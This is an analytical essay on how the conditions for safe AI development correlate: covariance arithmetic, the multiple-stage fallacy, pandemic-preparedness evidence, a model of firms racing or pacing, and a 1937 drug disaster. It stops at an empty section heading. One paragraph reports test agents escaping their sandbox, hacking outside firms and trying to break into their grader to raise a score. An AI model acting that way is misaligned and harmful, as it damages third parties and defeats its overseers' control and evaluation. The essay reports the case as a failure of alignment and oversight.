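# Negative correlations and trade-offs among the conditions for safe AI development

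## Conditions for safe AI development and how their probabilities combine

In discussions of AI risk, a success condition is something that must hold if people are to develop advanced AI without catastrophe. Examples include a technical method that makes AI systems do what their developers intend, and competition mild enough to leave developers time to use that method. Writers who estimate the chance of catastrophe often list several such conditions, put a probability on each and combine the numbers. The result depends heavily on whether the conditions tend to hold together or whether one tends to fail when another holds, which the individual probabilities do not measure.

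People disagree about whether the conditions for safe AI development are positively or negatively correlated. On the common-cause view, a society able to solve the technical problem would probably also regulate well and keep its companies from rushing recklessly, so evidence that one condition will be met makes the others more likely too. The opposing view is that meeting one condition can make another less likely. For instance, a reliable safety method might convince companies that they can safely go faster. A third position is that the sign of the correlation varies with circumstances such as the cost of safety and the number of competitors. The dispute is over which causal paths connect the conditions and how strong they are, not over the probability theory, which is standard.

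### Five conditions

Lists of success conditions differ in length and wording. A list of five covers most of what the participants argue about:

1. **A working alignment method.** Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Somebody has to find a technique that still does this when systems become far more capable.
2. **Developers who adopt it.** The companies building the most capable systems use the method, including when it costs them something.
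3. **Restrained competition.** Fear of rivals does not push developers to build faster than safety work can follow.
4. **Oversight that catches failures.** Staff, outside evaluators or regulators notice when a system misbehaves, and are able to stop it.
5. **Responsible use.** The people who control a working, obedient system do not use it to cause mass harm.

Two essays by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, include most of these conditions but group them differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats loss of control over AI systems and human misuse of them as separate risks, both of which a commercial race to the bottom can make worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards a developer builds and tests. He says loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model,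 how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing or legally required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

An incident from July 2026 illustrates the fourth condition. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken out of their sealed test environment, got online and hacked Hugging Face, Modal Labs and possibly other firms. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Amodei notes that they also tried to break into the program that graded them. Alignment and oversight both failed in this incident, but a single case is weak evidence of how often they fail together.

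The second condition depends largely on the *alignment tax*, which is the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system safe. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance, the expense of doing the alignment work, and the delay before release. Leike measures lost performance in computing power. If an aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned model, its tax is 100%. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between finding ways to pay the tax and finding ways to reduce it. Reducing the tax falls under the first condition and paying it under the second. At least one correlation among the five conditions therefore looks positive, since more developers will adopt a method with a lower tax. The third condition also affects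 adoption. Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a significant tax unless somebody enforces alignment standards on all of them.

*Racing* means developing as fast as possible because rivals might arrive first. Gan (2026) argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that companies have an economic incentive to race, because a company that speeds up keeps the gain from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds, since a catastrophe would ruin its rivals as well. In Gan's illustrative example, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff.

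*Pacing* means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development, the development of the most capable systems, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei stresses that he does not mean halting training or technical progress. Gan uses the word slightly more broadly, to include a pause. The idea has support within the industry. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading companies, including senior executives, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

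The *hazard* is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, per month or per year, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives about an 11% probability of catastrophe. The figure is slightly below 12% because each later month adds risk only if the earlier months passed safely.

### What multiplication assumes

Suppose a forecaster gives each of the five conditions an 80% chance and believes that success requires all of them. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.8⁵, or about a 33% chance of success.

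The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent. The probability of all five always equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second *given that the first holds*, times the probability of the third given that the first two hold, and so on. A forecaster who uses 80% for every factor assumes that learning that the earlier conditions held would not change the probability of the next one. This could be true, but the forecaster needs a reason to believe it.

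Small departures from independence matter because they compound. If every condition still has a stand-alone probability of 80%, but each one after the first has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the probability that all of them hold rises from 33% to 52%. If that chance is 75% instead, the probability falls from 33% to 25%.

With two conditions, A and B, one term captures the whole departure from independence:

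P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) + Cov(A, B)

Here P(A) is the probability that A holds, and Cov(A, B) is the *covariance* of A and B. The covariance is positive when A and B hold together more often than independence would predict, negative when they do so less often, and zero when they are independent. Its size depends on how likely A and B each are, so people usually quote the *correlation* instead. The correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B)), which puts it on a scale from −1 to +1.

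If A is a working alignment method, B is restrained competition, and each has a 50% chance, the divisor in the correlation formula is 0.25. A correlation of +0.6 therefore means a covariance of 0.15, and a correlation of −0.6 means a covariance of −0.15. The chance of having both is 25% if they are independent, 40% with the positive correlation and 10% with the negative one. The table lists the probabilities of the other outcomes.

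| Correlation | Both hold | Only A | Only B | Neither | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| +0.6 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| −0.6 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 90% |

A and B each have a 50% chance in every row, but the chance of getting both varies fourfold across the rows, so a forecaster who reports only those two figures leaves it undetermined. The rows also differ in how good news about A should change the forecast for B. If researchers announced an alignment method that really worked, a forecaster using the second row should raise the chance of restrained competition from 50% to 80%, while one using the third row should cut it to 20%.

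These correlations are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. A forecaster is also limited in which negative values to choose, because a large group of conditions cannot all be strongly negatively correlated with one another.

### When either condition would be enough

So far success has required both conditions. Some safeguards work differently, in that either one would prevent the catastrophe without the other. The relevant formula is then

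P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

and the covariance, which sits inside the last term, now counts against success. The last column of the table gives the results: a 75% chance that at least one safeguard holds under independence, 60% when the correlation is +0.6, and 90% when it is −0.6. The order has reversed. Two safeguards that succeed in the same situations duplicate each other and then fail together, whereas safeguards that succeed in different situations cover each other's gaps. Negative correlation therefore hurts when success requires both conditions and helps when one can replace the other.

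Much writing on AI safety concerns the second situation. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine defense in depth, the engineering practice of using several protections so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. They imagine ten safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is still 10%, and nine of the ten techniques have added nothing. Dung and Mai then go through seven real alignment techniques and seven ways they might fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share failure modes. One of the seven failure modes is a low willingness or ability to pay the alignment tax, which they call a safety tax.

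Suppose the ten techniques are instead ten requirements that must all hold, each met 90% of the time. The chance of success is 35% if the requirements are independent and 90% if they are perfectly correlated. Correlation therefore makes success more likely here, whereas it made the stack of protections more likely to fail.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) also considers alternatives, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful systems turn out to have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals. If each of these four layers of protection has a 50% chance of success, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. This calculation does not assume independence, because the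 paper defines each 50% as the chance that a layer succeeds given that the earlier layers have failed. These conditional probabilities account for correlations between the layers, but they are hard to estimate. A forecaster must judge, for example, how well oversight would work in a world where both a ban and alignment have already failed, and such a world may not have competent overseers. A forecaster who uses the unconditional chance of good oversight instead is unknowingly assuming independence. Such errors can change the result greatly, since the probability of destruction is about 66% if each layer has a 10% chance of success and 0.01% if each has a 90% chance.

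The terminology can be confusing because some writers list the conditions for disaster and others the conditions for success. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, another Effective Altruism Forum entry, calls a risk model conjunctive if disaster requires several things to happen together, and disjunctive if any of several things would cause it. Its conjunctive example is a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith, in which six premises must all be true for catastrophe to follow. Its disjunctive example is a 2022 essay by Nate Soares, who holds that many separate things must go right. Positive correlation among Carlsmith's premises makes catastrophe more likely than multiplying their stand-alone probabilities would suggest. In a model like Soares's, positive correlation among the things that must go right makes catastrophe less likely than the same method would suggest.

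As the same entry points out, real cases mix the two patterns, and the five conditions do too. An alignment method is useless unless developers adopt it, so success requires both. Alignment and oversight can partly replace each other, because good oversight might catch a badly aligned system before it does serious damage, and a well-aligned system gives overseers less to catch. Responsible use has no obvious substitute among the technical conditions, because a system that faithfully does what its operator wants will also do so for a malicious operator. Whether a negative correlation is harmful therefore depends on which pair of conditions it concerns. It would be harmful between method and adoption, but could even be reassuring between alignment and oversight, provided it meant that each tends to be strong where the other is weak.

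### Correlation and cause

Hospitals save lives, yet people who have recently been in hospital die at a higher rate than people who have not. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, 1,000 are seriously ill. Of these, 800 go to hospital, and 10% of them die within the year. The other 200 stay at home, and 30% of them die. None of the 9,000 healthy people goes to hospital, and 1% of them die. The death rate is therefore 10% for hospital patients and about 1.6% for everyone else, even though going to hospital cuts a sick person's risk by two thirds. Illness causes this correlation because it makes people more likely both to go to hospital and to die.

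The two facts about the town are useful to different people. An insurer who knows only that a customer spent last week in hospital should expect a higher risk of death. A sick person deciding whether to go to hospital should ignore the comparison with healthy people at home and ask how treatment would change their own risk.

Two conditions for safe AI development can be positively correlated in a forecast even if meeting one makes the other harder to meet. A forecaster does not know how competent governments and companies will be, and so considers many possible worlds. Worlds with capable institutions may well have both a working alignment method and restrained competition, while worlds with poor institutions have neither, so the two conditions correlate positively across worlds. Yet within each world, a working method could make companies race harder than they otherwise would have. The correlation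 across worlds matters for forecasting, but anyone deciding whether to fund alignment research, or whether to pair it with rules on speed, needs to know about the effect within each world.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a person choosing a safety strategy should look at the probability of doom given that strategy, rather than an overall probability that already includes guesses about what people will choose. This is right, provided the probability is the one that would result from *adopting* the strategy. The worlds in which people happen to adopt it may differ in other ways, just as people in hospital differ from other people in ways that being in hospital didn't cause.

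In the second of his essays, Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, causal effects between the conditions matter, because an action aimed at one condition may also affect the others.

A causal trade-off can also make B less likely where A holds without making it more likely where A fails. The earlier table cannot show this, because it held the overall chance of B at 50%, so any drop in B's chance where A held was offset by a rise where A failed. Suppose instead that two independent conditions each start at 50%, and that a trade-off then lowers the chance of B to 20% if A succeeds but leaves it at 50% if A fails. The overall chance of B falls to 35%. The chance of having both is 10%, as in the table's third row, but the chance of having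 at least one is 75%, the same as under independence and below the table's 90%. This kind of trade-off therefore makes success less likely when both conditions are required, and no more likely when either is enough.

A negative correlation between alternative safeguards can also do damage if the first success is only temporary. Cappelen and colleagues construct a case in which a powerful AI system could destroy a small city, but a safety technology prevents it. Because no disaster occurs, nobody stops AI development, and companies build a stronger system that gets around the old safety technology and destroys humanity. Oversight and a ban were alternatives, so losing the ban would have done no harm if oversight had kept working, but oversight worked only long enough to remove the pressure for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues say this hidden harm is hard to estimate, since it depends on how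 likely an accident is to lead to a ban and how much a ban would help. They also weigh it against the harm that prevention avoids, and they do not conclude that people should let accidents happen.

Whether a safety improvement encourages or discourages racing can depend on what it improves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that each choose a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (racing), while a safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a steady rate. The hazard is zero as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard is positive and does not fall as the gap widens. The firms care only about profit, which a disaster would end for both. When the hazard above the threshold is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither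 firm gains by changing course alone, and pacing is not. When the hazard is high, only pacing is an equilibrium, and in between both are. A safety improvement that makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold can therefore tip the firms into racing, while one that makes the threshold rise faster tends to favor pacing.

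## The view that one cause, general competence, lifts every condition

Optimists usually make the common-cause argument, but one of its clearest statements comes from Nate Soares, a pessimist whose 2022 essay was used above as the example of a disjunctive risk model. He puts the chance of ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) above 90% within our lifetimes. He still accepts that the things that must go right are positively correlated, and he attributes this to general competence.

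His list covers much the same ground as the five conditions, in finer detail. Some way of using early AGI to prevent a catastrophe has to exist, and a leading organization has to know of it and accept it. That organization also needs time, which probably means it is years ahead of its rivals or all of them are very cautious. Governments must not interfere. Alignment researchers have to foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they must do much of the work before an AGI exists to study. The organization has to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under heavy social and time pressure, notice warning signs, avoid splitting up and keep its technology from leaking. Soares leaves misuse out of the model.

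He then anticipates the objection that one shouldn't multiply low probabilities for correlated items. He agrees that these items are correlated. Solving one of the problems is evidence of an ability to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. He adds that listing more problems, however many, cannot push his estimate below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence.

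Competence might improve many of the conditions because people who can tell a real alignment solution from a fake one are useful in a research team, in the executive meeting that decides which method to adopt, and in a regulator's office. Political will could work similarly. A government willing to spend money and accept delay could fund alignment research, make every company bear the alignment tax, and staff an agency able to stop a dangerous release. One cause would then improve four of the five conditions, and it might also help with responsible use.

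### How the floor works

Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, in which case it meets every condition. Otherwise, it has a 20% chance of meeting each condition, independently of the rest. Each condition then has a 28% chance overall. Multiplying 28% by itself for five conditions gives about 0.2%, but the chance of meeting all five in this model is slightly above 10%. With 20 conditions, the product is practically zero, while the chance of meeting them all is still about 10%.

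An optimist can accept the pessimist's model, including how the conditions depend on one another, and change only the probability that the world is competent. If that probability is 90%, each condition has a 92% chance of being met. Multiplying the chances for five conditions gives 66%, but the model's chance of meeting all five is 90%.

The floor stays fixed as conditions are added only because the model assumes that a competent humanity meets every one. If a competent humanity meets each condition 95% of the time, the pessimist's chance of success is about 8% with five conditions and 4% with 20. Adding real requirements can therefore still lower the estimate, though much more slowly than multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities would. Soares could answer that by competence he means the ability to solve whatever problems AGI turns out to pose. The floor would then be true by definition,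 and the forecaster would have to estimate how likely such demanding competence is.

Soares thinks such competence is unlikely, and his main evidence is the COVID-19 pandemic. He says the US federal government responded by banning private testing, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and warning citizens not to use such equipment. He expects the response to AI to be no better, and he doubts that a frightening AI accident would make people act more sensibly, since the pandemic was a warning of the same kind. He writes that his argument would be overturned if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AGI than it appears to be about everything else. The statement in which more than 1,200 AI workers asked for help in building tools for a slowdown is some evidence of such a change, though it is easier to ask for these tools than to use them.

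Soares also observes that technical researchers see the disorder in their own field and imagine that policy is better run, while policy people imagine the reverse. If competence is shared across fields, both groups are mistaken. Someone who knows that one field is in poor shape should expect less of the others, and the common-cause view gives no reason to expect one capable group to rescue the rest.

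Soares says in the essay that some items on his list trade off, since good enough technical solutions might remove the need for good teamwork or good global coordination. He means that one item can replace another, not that achieving one makes the other harder to achieve. Such replacement makes survival more likely than a model requiring every item would imply. This is a second reason, besides correlation, to think that simply multiplying the items' probabilities gives too low an estimate.

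### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares anticipates an objection that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk with whom he largely agrees, named the multiple stage fallacy. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, posted on Facebook in March 2016, criticized a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 had given Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver divided the race into six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets put his chance at about 75%, while Silver's figures implied 25%.

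Yudkowsky finds three errors in such forecasts. Forecasters multiply stand-alone probabilities instead of conditional ones. They treat every stage as necessary, although there may be ways around some of them. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so any event looks unlikely once they split it into enough stages. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage can give a ten-stage event a probability of at most 11%. Reaching 80% for the whole event would require conditional probabilities averaging about 98%, which looks overconfident to most people.

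Knowing about the first error does not fully protect against it. Yudkowsky suspects that people who merely imagine the earlier successes change their minds too little, compared with how much they would if they saw them happen. In the pessimist's model above, seeing one condition met should raise the chance that humanity is competent from 10% to 36%, and the chance of meeting the next condition from 28% to 49%. After three successes, the fourth condition has a 95% chance, a figure that few people who had given each condition 28% would think to write down.

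Yudkowsky advises against forecasting an event by dividing it into stages, but several readers disagreed. One who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research program, recalled that its top forecasters used such breakdowns all the time. Others complained that the name "multiple-stage fallacy" implies that dividing an event into stages is itself the mistake. This complaint is fair, since the usual mistake is in the numbers forecasters choose.

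The charge also doesn't settle whether the correlation is positive or negative. Conditional probabilities rose along Silver's list presumably because a single cause, Trump's strength with Republican voters, helped him at every stage. The same issue came up over cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later. Jeff Kaufman had broken down its odds of success, Yudkowsky called the result an egregious case of the fallacy, and Kaufman answered in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). One reader of the exchange noted that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the reader said, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would shrink most of the later obstacles but could make some of them grow. Anyone who accuses a pessimist about AI of the fallacy has to show that success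 in the earlier conditions makes the later ones more likely, and the common-cause view is an argument that it does.

Soares writes that he might be accused of the dual of this fallacy. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, describes this reverse error, in which a long list of ways for something to happen makes it look nearly certain. In the earlier example of ten requirements, each met 90% of the time, a forecaster who wrongly assumed independence would put the chance of at least one failure at 65% when it was really 10%.

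### Preparedness scores and COVID-19 deaths

The common-cause view assumes that a generally capable society will also handle new problems well. Soares uses the pandemic as an anecdote against American competence, but it also allows a more systematic test of this assumption, because researchers had scored almost every country's readiness just before it began.

The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security released the Global Health Security Index in October 2019, having developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, on their health systems, on their compliance with international norms, and on their "risk environment", which covers political, social and economic vulnerability. According to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, a 2021 commentary,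 the United States came first with 83.5 points and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand scored 54.0.

In early studies, the Global Health Security Index predicted COVID-19 outcomes poorly. In *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020), Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues found a correlation of +0.31 between a country's score and its COVID-19 deaths per million people up to July 1, 2020, so countries rated as better prepared tended to report more deaths. The score had no significant effect once they included the share of the population aged 65 or over, and each extra percentage point of older people went with a 10% higher death rate. The score also did little to predict how soon a country found its first case, which depended mainly on air travel from China. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*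 (2020) reports the result in its title for the OECD countries, which are mostly rich. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) concludes that the index failed in most of the published tests.

The result also depended on timing. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between index score and death rate was +0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates, as the makers of the index would have expected.

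The raw comparison is distorted because countries with high scores tend to have older populations, whom the virus killed far more often, and to count their dead more completely. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that official reports captured 75% of COVID-19 deaths in high-income countries and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. They also compared death rates over the first 300 days after each country's first case. In the reported figures, a score 10% higher went with a death rate 3% higher. After they corrected for under-reporting, the same difference in score went with a death rate 7% lower, and after they corrected for age as well, 10% lower. The margin of error on the last figure just reaches zero.

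*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, covers 183 countries through the end of 2021. It uses *excess deaths*, the number of deaths above what a country would expect in normal times, which depend less on how many people the country tests. To correct for age, the researchers applied American death rates for each age group to every country's population and divided the country's excess deaths by the result. The correlation with the index was +0.11 before this correction, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and −0.39 after it. The correlation remained after adjusting for national income, and the 2019 and 2021 editions of the index gave nearly identical results.

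This is the best evidence that the index measured something useful, but it depends on the source of the excess-death figures. Ledesma and colleagues used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a health research center. When they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead, the association vanished. They point out that these alternatives rely more heavily on reported deaths, which would bring back some of the under-counting. But IHME's figures are also model estimates, and if its model fills gaps in the data with variables that track national development, it could create part of the correlation. Some of the paper's authors also work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped to make the index.

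Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also used IHME data and corrected for age and under-reporting, but found no meaningful association with preparedness scores in 177 countries. They looked separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died, and adjusted for more background factors, including altitude, population density and body weight. The results of two large studies using data from the same institute therefore differ on whether preparedness scores predicted outcomes. Prasiska, Osei and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Health Security Index and Its Role*, reviewed 20 studies of the index and national responses and also found mixed results.

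The two studies agree more closely on which factors accompanied good outcomes. Bollyky and colleagues found fewer infections where people trusted each other and their government and where corruption was low. They calculate that, if the link is causal, raising trust between people in every country to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections worldwide by 40%. In the 2023 paper by Ledesma and colleagues, the risk environment had a correlation of −0.59 with age-adjusted deaths, and it was the only category whose association held with other death estimates. Government effectiveness, one of its components, had a correlation of −0.60. The correlations for practicing emergency response plans (−0.12) and running an emergency operations system (−0.03) were not distinguishable from zero.

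This pattern partly supports the common-cause view. The general quality of a country's government and society predicted its performance better than specific preparations did, as we would expect if broad competence caused many particular successes. The specific capacities also tend to occur together. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, report that advanced economies score higher on average than emerging ones in all six categories, by between 7 and 16 points. But even a correlation of −0.60 accounts for only about a third of the variation between countries, and the overall index's correlation of −0.39 accounts for about 15%. The index is an imperfect measure, so competence itself might predict more, but a forecaster judging AI developers and regulators also has only imperfect measures.

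Jang and colleagues found that, across 59 countries, higher preparedness scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. The association weakened when they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, and in most years it was not statistically significant within either group. This suggests that much of the overall result reflects the difference between richer and poorer countries. Preparedness may still have helped among rich countries, since correlations are harder to detect in smaller groups with a narrower range of scores. The finding matters for AI because most of the governments and companies that will decide how frontier AI develops are already capable, like the richer countries, and among those countries the scores did little to predict which would do well.

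The United States, which had the highest score, did badly for its income. In the 2023 comparison by Ledesma and colleagues, its age-adjusted mortality was only the 41st lowest among 57 high-income countries, while New Zealand's was among the four lowest. The researchers attribute the American result to differing state strategies, early rules that delayed diagnostic testing, and mixed public messages. The United States had laboratories, plans and trained staff but did not coordinate their use. If a country has excellent AI researchers and well-funded evaluators, a forecaster should therefore raise the estimate for the remaining conditions only modestly until there is some evidence that the country's institutions can act together.

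## The view that success in one condition weakens another

Restraint is difficult because a company that delays a release loses revenue, and a legislature that regulates an industry has to overrule people who profit from it. People mostly accept these losses and conflicts when something has gone wrong or when they can see that it might. Engineers who remove the visible danger may therefore also remove the reason for restraint. A better alignment method could then lead to fiercer competition and weaker oversight than a worse one would have.

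This view is compatible with much of the common-cause view. A competent society may regulate better than an incompetent one, but still regulate less than it would have if its engineers had failed.

Losing restraint only matters if some danger remains that restraint would have prevented. If an alignment method worked on every future system and nobody could misuse the results, there would be little need for restraint. The worry is about methods that remove visible dangers but leave others in place. A method might work on today's systems and fail on much more capable ones, like the safety technology in Cappelen and colleagues' example of the small city. Even then, the method's direct benefit could exceed the harm from lost restraint. A formal model helps to show what this depends on.

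### Two firms and a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh ask when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms choose speeds between zero and one while a safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that races at speed one for a year gains one unit. The more capable firm sets the frontier. Because g is less than one, a racing firm's capability grows faster than the threshold.

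Once the frontier is above the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good. Until one happens, each firm earns profit at the rate

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

Here α measures how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how fast its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at rate r.

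Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on strategies in which a firm's speed depends only on the two firms' current capabilities and the current threshold. They compare two patterns of behavior, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, and a leader that is not too far above the threshold waits. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at speed g.

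The calculation is easiest if the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the values of the two patterns, in multiples of a firm's current annual profit, are:

Pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

Racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Suppose α is 0.20, β is 0.10, g is 0.5 and r is 0.15. Under pacing, profits then grow by about 5% a year without risk, and pacing is worth 10. Under racing, profits grow by about 10% a year as long as no disaster happens, and racing is worth 7.7 if the hazard is 8% a year and 14.3 if it is 2%.

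The firms' choices depend on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is the extra profit growth the firms get by racing together instead of pacing together. It is 5% in the example, and if the hazard is below that, the extra growth is worth the risk to them. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a firm gives up by slowing to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing. It is 10% in the example. The table applies these cutoffs to several hazards.

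| Hazard above the threshold | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Patterns that are equilibria | Chance of disaster within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10 | 5.9 | Pacing | 0% |
| 8% | 10 | 7.7 | Pacing or racing | 0% or 55% |
| 4% | 10 | 11.1 | Racing | 33% |
| 2% | 10 | 14.3 | Racing | 18% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 18.2 | Racing | 5% |

At low hazards, pacing collapses because either firm can secure the value of racing by itself. Its rival cannot go faster than full speed, so a racing firm sets the frontier and faces the same hazard whatever the rival does, and it earns more if the rival is slower. Even a threat to race forever after any breach cannot sustain permanent pacing at a 2% hazard, because the firms would rather race forever than keep pacing.

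At 8%, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this alone. A leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing gets a short safe period, loses its lead, and then faces the hazard anyway. Above 10%, even that short period is worth slowing down for, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Suppose researchers cut the hazard from 12% to 2%. Firms that had been pacing now start to race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years rises from zero to 18%. If they race forever, a disaster is eventually certain. The firms still gain, because they count a disaster only as lost profit, and most of the profit they lose is far in the future. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to everybody else would be easier to keep at a safe pace.

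At 8%, the firms might be either racing or restraining themselves. If they are already racing, the same cut to 2% reduces the ten-year risk from 55% to 18%, and further progress to 0.5% reduces it again. So technical success backfires in this model only when it lowers the hazard below the level at which firms were restraining themselves, or soon would have. On this account, someone who thinks AI companies are racing now and will keep racing whatever happens has no reason to worry about making the race less dangerous.

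### Progress that favors restraint

Raising g instead of changing λ has the opposite effect. If the threshold rises at speed 0.9, a pacing firm gives up only a tenth of the possible growth, and pacing is worth 16.7. Racing at a 2% hazard is still worth 14.3, because a constant hazard does not depend on how far the firms have outrun the threshold. In the example, pacing becomes an equilibrium again as soon as g reaches 0.8.

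Fudenberg and Koh prove this more generally, for hazards that grow with the distance above the threshold, provided each further step adds no more danger than the one before. Faster safety progress then makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms stay closer to the threshold, but it also reduces what they gain by racing, and the second effect is at least as large. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

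This distinction is harder to draw in practice than in the model. Better containment, which limits what a misbehaving system can reach, seems to reduce the hazard above the threshold. A research program that reliably produces alignment methods for each new generation of systems seems to make the threshold rise faster. A single breakthrough that raised the threshold once but left its speed unchanged would let the firms race safely until they had used up the new margin, and they would then face the same choice as before. Much safety research probably has more than one of these effects, and funders would need to know their relative sizes to predict how the research would affect competition.

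The timing of restraint matters too. Firms already above the threshold have to pause until it catches up with them, and the hazard continues during the pause. At 8% in the example, two evenly matched firms would rather race than pause for more than about 2.3 years. If the danger becomes obvious only after firms have gone far beyond what they can safely handle, it may therefore be too late to slow them.

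Less hazard can also make oversight more important. In an extension of the model, each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a system, so a firm can build a lead by racing in secret. With the numbers above, pacing can last with a detection delay of up to about eight years if the hazard is 8%, but only about two years if it is 6%. At 5%, any delay makes pacing fail. A lower hazard reduces the penalty for cheating, so rivals must be able to detect it sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. Amodei committed Anthropic to such an arrangement in September 2026, promising a team of evaluators the same kind of continuing access that employees have.

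### A drug disaster and a stalled law

The firms in the model know how large the hazard is, but real companies and governments have to guess. Accidents are one of the few things that can change many people's guesses at once, so the visibility of the danger matters to the argument as well as the danger itself.

American drug regulation provides a well-known example. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the mixture's flavor and appearance but not its toxicity, and no law required a toxicity test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In June 1938 Congress passed a new law requiring manufacturers to show that a new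 drug was safe before selling it.

The demand for reform was already four years old when the disaster happened, but the disaster made the bill hard to oppose and affected what went into it. Had the chemist picked a harmless solvent, those patients would have lived, and Congress might have left the old law in place for years. The 1938 law that followed proved valuable in the early 1960s, when the Food and Drug Administration used its review powers under it to hold up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries.

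A single case cannot show how often this happens. People remember the sulfanilamide deaths partly because a law followed, while disasters that led to no reform are easier to forget. The case does show that a technical success, here a safe solvent, could have had a downside that nobody at the time could have seen.

### The incidents and calls of 2026

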